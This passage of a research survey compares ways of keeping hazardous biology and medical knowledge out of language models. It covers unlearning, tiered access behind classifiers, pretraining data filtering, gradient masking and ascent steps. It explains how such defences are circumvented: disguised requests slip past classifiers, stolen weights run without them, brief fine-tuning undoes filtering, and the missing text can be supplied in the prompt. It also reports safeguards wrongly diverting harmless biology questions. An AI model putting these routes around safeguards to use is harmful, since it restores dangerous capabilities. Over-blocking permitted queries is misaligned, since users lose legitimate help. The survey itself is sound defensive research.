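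A critic could reply that a capability made from many parts should be easier to disable, because removing any essential part would break it. Li and colleagues reason this way about cyberweapons, which need several components. On this view, a developer can disable the capability by removing just the components with the fewest legitimate uses.

The weakness of this reply is that a model can also get information from outside its weights. A user can give it documents, or it can search the web. If the model still understands the underlying science, it can then read and apply the details that unlearning removed.

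Removing details may still make harmful projects harder, because the user has to know what is missing, find a reliable source and recognise when the source is wrong. Suppose unlearning removes five necessary details and a user has an 80% chance of finding each one elsewhere. If those chances are independent, the user finds all five only $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of the time. The numbers are made up, and assuming independence overstates the benefit of unlearning, since someone who can find four of the details can probably find the fifth. Experts would lose little, so the benefit would come mainly from stopping people who lack the training to manage without the model. It would be smaller if the model could search for the missing details for them.

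So the fourth premise is a reason not to treat unlearning as a complete defence, but it doesn't show that unlearning is useless. WMDP can't show how useful unlearning is, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how long a project takes or whether it succeeds.

### Restricting access instead of deleting

A developer can also leave the knowledge in the model and control who may use it. Li and colleagues proposed giving the public an unlearned model and reserving the original for approved users such as virologists and security professionals. The developer would have to verify who those users are and what they intend.

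Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricts access to dangerous knowledge without deleting it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 "are the same underlying model". They differ in their safeguards. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026).

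Such safeguards can also catch harmless requests, as they did with an earlier model, Fable 5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic said that a less capable model would answer queries on some topics in Fable 5's place. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Constantin reports that the safeguards initially caught almost all biology questions. Anthropic justified this by saying its tests had found that the model could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift".

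In August, Anthropic changed the safeguards so that about 85% fewer biology requests were passed to the other model. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly reach Fable 5, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. In the WMDP experiments, unlearning also damaged biology knowledge most in virology. Restricting access doesn't avoid the dual-use problem, but it lets the developer treat users differently. A vaccine researcher can apply for access to Mythos, whereas deleting a fact removes it for everyone who uses that copy of the model.

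Restrictions are also easier to adjust. Anthropic revised the rules for its classifiers, the small AI systems that flag risky requests, over several weeks. Restrictions can have little effect on other abilities, too. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene. This difference isn't directly comparable with the losses from unlearning, which come from different tests and much smaller models.

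The main drawback of relying on safeguards is that the dangerous knowledge remains available to anyone who gets past them. A classifier can miss a disguised request, and someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifier. Truly removing the knowledge would protect against both. Suppressing it may help with disguised requests, but it protects much less against someone who has the weights, because further training can restore much of what the model stopped saying.

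Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developers can't enforce access restrictions after release. These developers have the most to gain from deletion, but they need the knowledge to be actually removed, and current unlearning methods haven't been shown to do that for knowledge learned in pretraining. This gap is the main reason to consider data filtering.

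## Keeping dangerous knowledge from being learned

If knowledge is hard to remove because of how a model learns it, developers could act during pretraining instead of afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) bases this proposal on evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. The simplest method is data filtering, which removes chosen material from the pretraining text. If a fact never appears in that text, the model never sees it repeated or reworded there, and a model that never learned the fact already meets the strictest standard of removal.

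Kandpal and colleagues' experiment with trivia questions was in effect an early test of filtering, but it removed about 30% of the text collection. Filtering is only practical if a developer can withhold a dangerous subject by removing a much smaller share of the text.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology relevant to weapons. Their filter first checks each document for specialist terms that a language model had picked out of WMDP's biology forget set. About 92% of documents pass this check and stay in. A small classifier then scores the rest to determine which to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

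In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that failed the first check. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.4% from a final part that used more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final part only, where it removed 5.0%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, unlike those in Kandpal and colleagues' experiment.

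O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, so a high score partly reflects skill at guessing. To measure the effect of filtering better, they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model scores each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On multiple choice, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking lowered scores further. Circuit breaking is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's hidden states on harmful text. Filtering caused no visible loss on tests of common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology.

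The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been withheld, more than ten times as much as methods applied after pretraining could withstand. When the researchers trained the models on unrelated Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. Unrelated text can teach a model little about the missing biology, so the circuit-broken models must have had the knowledge all along.

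Adding false information on top of filtering didn't help. When O'Brien and colleagues mixed in documents with deliberately wrong biology, scores often rose, perhaps because text that merely resembled biology made the models better at guessing. Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the difference arises because a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, but not to insult someone.

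### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents from training data can also remove useful text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from stray phrases in English web pages, and deleting those pages to prevent this would have removed a lot of English. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to test for dangerous abilities, they withheld medical knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

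The researchers tried two versions, loss masking and removal. Loss masking leaves the medical words in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces the words with a blank placeholder, so the model never processes them. To find the words, the researchers labelled a sample of text using a larger model's internal features that respond to medical content, then trained a small classifier on those labels.

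They measured the result as a slowdown in training,

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{matched}}},$$

where $C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the computation spent on the filtered model and $C_{\text{matched}}$ is the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. In other words, removing tokens left the model about as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Both figures grew with model size.

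The larger figure probably overstates the effect of token filtering, because a model that was never trained to produce medical words will have a high loss on text full of them, whatever else it knows. But the filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect on subjects less related to medicine.

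A model with little medical knowledge can still learn to recognise medical questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. After token removal, the model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did. The document-filtered model learned the rule badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer might struggle to set different rules for each.

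### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering throws away text that trusted users might want a model to have learned from. The alternative is to train on everything but control where the model stores the dangerous knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed selective gradient masking for this purpose in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). Wybitul and colleagues later used it in their experiment on entanglement, where labelled biology articles updated only a small set of reserved weights and most other text updated every weight. After training, the developer removes the knowledge by setting the reserved weights to zero. If the developer keeps a copy from before this step, one training run produces both a model with the dangerous knowledge for approved users and a model without it for everyone else.

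The method's main attraction is that it still works when some text is mislabelled. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When they deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. It had therefore learned the equivalent of less than 1% of the unlabelled text, whereas a model trained with filtering would have learned from all of it.

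The method works on unlabelled text because training tends to update the weights that already handle similar text. Once the reserved weights handle Spanish, an unlabelled Spanish story mostly changes those weights. The researchers confirmed this by measuring the size of the updates. Leakage also shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although all of these models are tiny.

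They then tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared gradient masking with a filter that removed the biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Gradient masking needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

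*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the technique to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Training on hazardous text updates one group of experts, and training on general text updates the others. Those other experts already hold some hazardous knowledge, which is supposed to decay because the general text doesn't reinforce it. Such accidental forgetting can leave knowledge recoverable, so this step would need the same tests as unlearning.

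### A switch for every source

Reserving weights for each subject becomes impractical when a developer may need to remove any one of millions of documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) addresses this by letting the reserved parts overlap. In each feed-forward layer of its one-billion-parameter model, 500 units are always active and another 8,000 form a shared pool. Each of about six million Wikipedia articles activates its own random set of 100 units from the pool. Two articles share an average of only 1.25 of these units (100 × 100 / 8,000).

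Training does not require labels showing which facts belong to which article. Suppose only one article gives the year a certain bridge opened. Training on that article updates both its own units and the always-active units, but training on every other article also changes the always-active units and disturbs what they have learned. The article's own units suffer much less interference, so they learn the fact first. Once the model predicts the year correctly, the updates shrink, and whatever the always-active units had learned of the fact fades. A fact that many articles repeat stays in the always-active units because training keeps reinforcing it there.

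To remove an article, the developer stops its units from switching on. Ghosal and colleagues compared the result with a model retrained without the article. Stopping the units removed facts that were missing from the retrained model, but kept facts that also appeared elsewhere or that the retrained model could infer. When gradient ascent and NPO were applied to an ordinary model, facts in related articles faded about as fast as the targeted facts.

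In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on web text and all seven Harry Potter books, with one set of units assigned to the books. With those units turned off, the model matched one that had never been trained on the books, both in its answers and in how fast it learned from Harry Potter text afterwards. By contrast, further training reversed the effect of negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method, in fewer than ten steps. The design did not clearly reduce general ability, as the model averaged 0.560 on four standard tests, compared with 0.555 for an ordinary model.

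This design is close to ideal for copyright or privacy requests, but it is awkward for dangerous knowledge because it removes sources rather than facts. If three articles describe the same hazardous technique, the model should still know the technique after one is removed, because the design preserves whatever several sources have in common. To make the technique removable, a developer would have to group all the hazardous documents as a single source before training.

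### Training against the knowledge

These methods aim to leave a model ignorant of a subject, but it can still learn the subject later. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make that learning harder. They filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed text, which trains the model to predict that text less well. They call this suppression during pretraining, although it aims to prevent learning rather than hide something the model has already learned.

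Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model, but here the ordinary training steps between the ascent steps repair most of the damage. The ascent steps add about 2% to the computation. An optimiser keeps running averages of past updates, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for the two kinds of step. When a 113-million-parameter model was trained with shared averages instead, its loss on biology text rose by 25.6 rather than 0.57. Its medical loss also rose much further, but nearly all of that extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of further training, so a poor score straight after training was again a bad guide to how long the effect would last.

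The table shows how many millions of tokens of further training on medical papers it took for each model to reach the medical loss of an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with ascent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
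| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, the ascent steps made the effect last about 20 times as long as filtering alone and 14 times as long as filtering followed by RMU. The loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than in the unfiltered model. The advantage grew with model size, though the researchers trained only one model for each setting and used gentler ascent steps for the largest.

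The lead of ascent steps over token filtering is less secure. By the end of the longest runs, the two largest models trained with ascent steps had lost their advantage on medical questions, as opposed to medical text. The 2.09 million tokens are also only 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens.

The ascent steps can be understood as a second barrier, which makes the missing knowledge harder to add. They don't make the removal more complete, since a model that never saw a subject already counts as free of it.

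### Why the durability figures differ so much

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 305 million tokens of further training, while Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after 100,000 tokens. Shilov and colleagues' results fall in between.

| | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Withheld subject | Further training, in tokens | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
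| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | Biology relevant to weapons | 305 million | Answers to questions |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 3.7 billion | Biology | 85–92 million | Loss on Wikipedia articles |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | About 21 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million | Loss on medical papers |

Unlike the other two figures, the first is the full length of a test, two passes through O'Brien and colleagues' biology text. It does not mark a point at which the filtered models caught up. O'Brien and colleagues also asked about specific facts, which a model has to learn more or less one by one.

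The kind of text is a more likely explanation for the difference than model size or the use of loss as the measure. Size can't be the main reason, because the smallest model in the table needed more than 800 times as much text as Glarou and Jaggi's, and neither can loss, because both experiments used it. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on educational web pages and tested on research papers, which have their own vocabulary, layout and stock phrases. A little further training on papers teaches this style and lowers the loss on every paper. A filtered model could therefore match the loss of the unfiltered one, which had no such training, while still knowing much less medicine.

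Shilov and colleagues' models had no such shortcut, because they had already learned Wikipedia's style from millions of articles on other subjects. To catch up, they had to learn biology, which took an amount of text equal to about two-thirds of the biology in the original collection.

The filters also left different gaps in knowledge. Medicine is a broad subject that appears all over the web, so Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model probably still learned a good deal about it and had less to catch up on. They also chose the training settings that closed the gap fastest for each model. None of these explanations has been tested directly. Giving the unfiltered model the same further training would be a useful check, and relearning tests of unlearning need the same kind of control.

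Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, RMU lasted for 13 million tokens, about a seventh as long as filtering. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, document filtering lasted only 1.5 times as long as RMU, but token removal lasted 13 times as long. Glarou and Jaggi's RMU figure isn't comparable because they applied RMU to an already filtered model. So filtering outlasts unlearning, but the margin depends heavily on the filter and the test.

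### What it costs to undo

Even the largest figure is a small amount of computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text.

In their own experiment, they withheld viral proteins from models that learn patterns in protein sequences. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged, and the effect grew with model size. But further training on the withheld sequences restored the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters. The price rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle in much larger models. Rathi and Radford found a less encouraging trend in language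 models, where larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to catch up.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps of further training could run thousands, but they expect that getting the text to train on would be the main obstacle. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. Protein sequences are an exception because most of the relevant ones are public. Filtering is therefore more useful when the withheld material is hard to find, as it is for the rare, specialist details that developers worry about most.

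### Choosing the target before training

Developers can use unlearning to respond to a danger discovered after a model is finished, whereas filtering would require them to pretrain the model again. The other methods are somewhat more flexible than filtering. With gradient masking, a developer must name the subject before training but can decide afterwards who gets the full version of the model. In Ghosal and colleagues' design, any source can be switched off later, but they describe handling requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem.

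Adding knowledge to a model is easier than removing it. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering arises early in training, and they infer that a developer could make a version for approved users by adding the withheld material back at a reasonable cost.

Even when a danger is known, it isn't obvious which text to withhold from training. Classifiers find documents about a dangerous subject, but a model can also gain a related ability from documents that don't mention that subject. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering as one of the most durable defences, but notes that researchers haven't established which training content leads to which capabilities.

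### What slips through a filter

Labels are never perfect. Rathi and Radford's best classifier differed from their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when they deliberately added errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this also removes more harmless text. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the relevant documents, but that only 44% of what it flags is relevant.

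The harm from missed documents depends on how common a fact is. Suppose a filter catches 98% of relevant documents and each miss is independent. A detail that appears in 20 documents then has a $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, chance of being removed completely. A fact that appears in 10,000 documents will remain in about 200, and BLOOM learned some facts from far fewer. Frequent facts are therefore harder to filter out, just as they are harder to unlearn.

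That calculation overstates how well filters work in one respect, because misses aren't independent. A filter built on English terms might miss every document in another language. Larger models may also learn from fewer examples. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse in models capable enough to learn a dangerous ability from the few samples that get through. Gradient masking is the only method here designed for this problem, and nobody has shown that it works in models near the size of current ones.

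### The cost to nearby science

O'Brien and colleagues found no general damage from filtering, but their measure of harmless biology covered only high-school and college courses. It left out virology, which overlaps too much with WMDP. In Li and colleagues' experiments, unlearning did the most damage to virology, so O'Brien and colleagues' result doesn't show that filtering harms it less.

Other experiments do show damage to knowledge related to the target. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44, compared with 0.03 on general questions. Some of this damage is unavoidable, since learning medicine helps a model with biology.

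Token filtering should reduce the damage, because it keeps the harmless sentences in a mixed document. Rathi and Radford did find a lower loss on biology text for the same loss on medical text. Glarou and Jaggi's results for questions are less clear. Dividing the rise in biology loss by the rise in medical loss gives about 0.35 for document filtering, 0.33 for token filtering, 0.24 for filtering followed by RMU, and 0.14 with ascent steps. These ratios are only rough because the methods differ in overall strength, but they show almost no advantage for token filtering. They also suggest that training against medicine separated it from biology better than withholding it did.

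### Putting the missing text in the prompt

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still use them when they appear in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and adding it to a filtered model gave better protection overall than either defence alone. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the text.

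How much this matters depends on who would supply the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. A novice, though, may need the model to explain the paper and apply it. Rathi and Radford add that a model without built-in knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which gives monitoring systems more to detect. This helps only if the developer runs the model.

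The same weakness could be useful for models that stay on a developer's own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could release one filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive papers only for approved users. A vaccine researcher would then get details from the library that the model had never learned, and other users would have only the filtered model.
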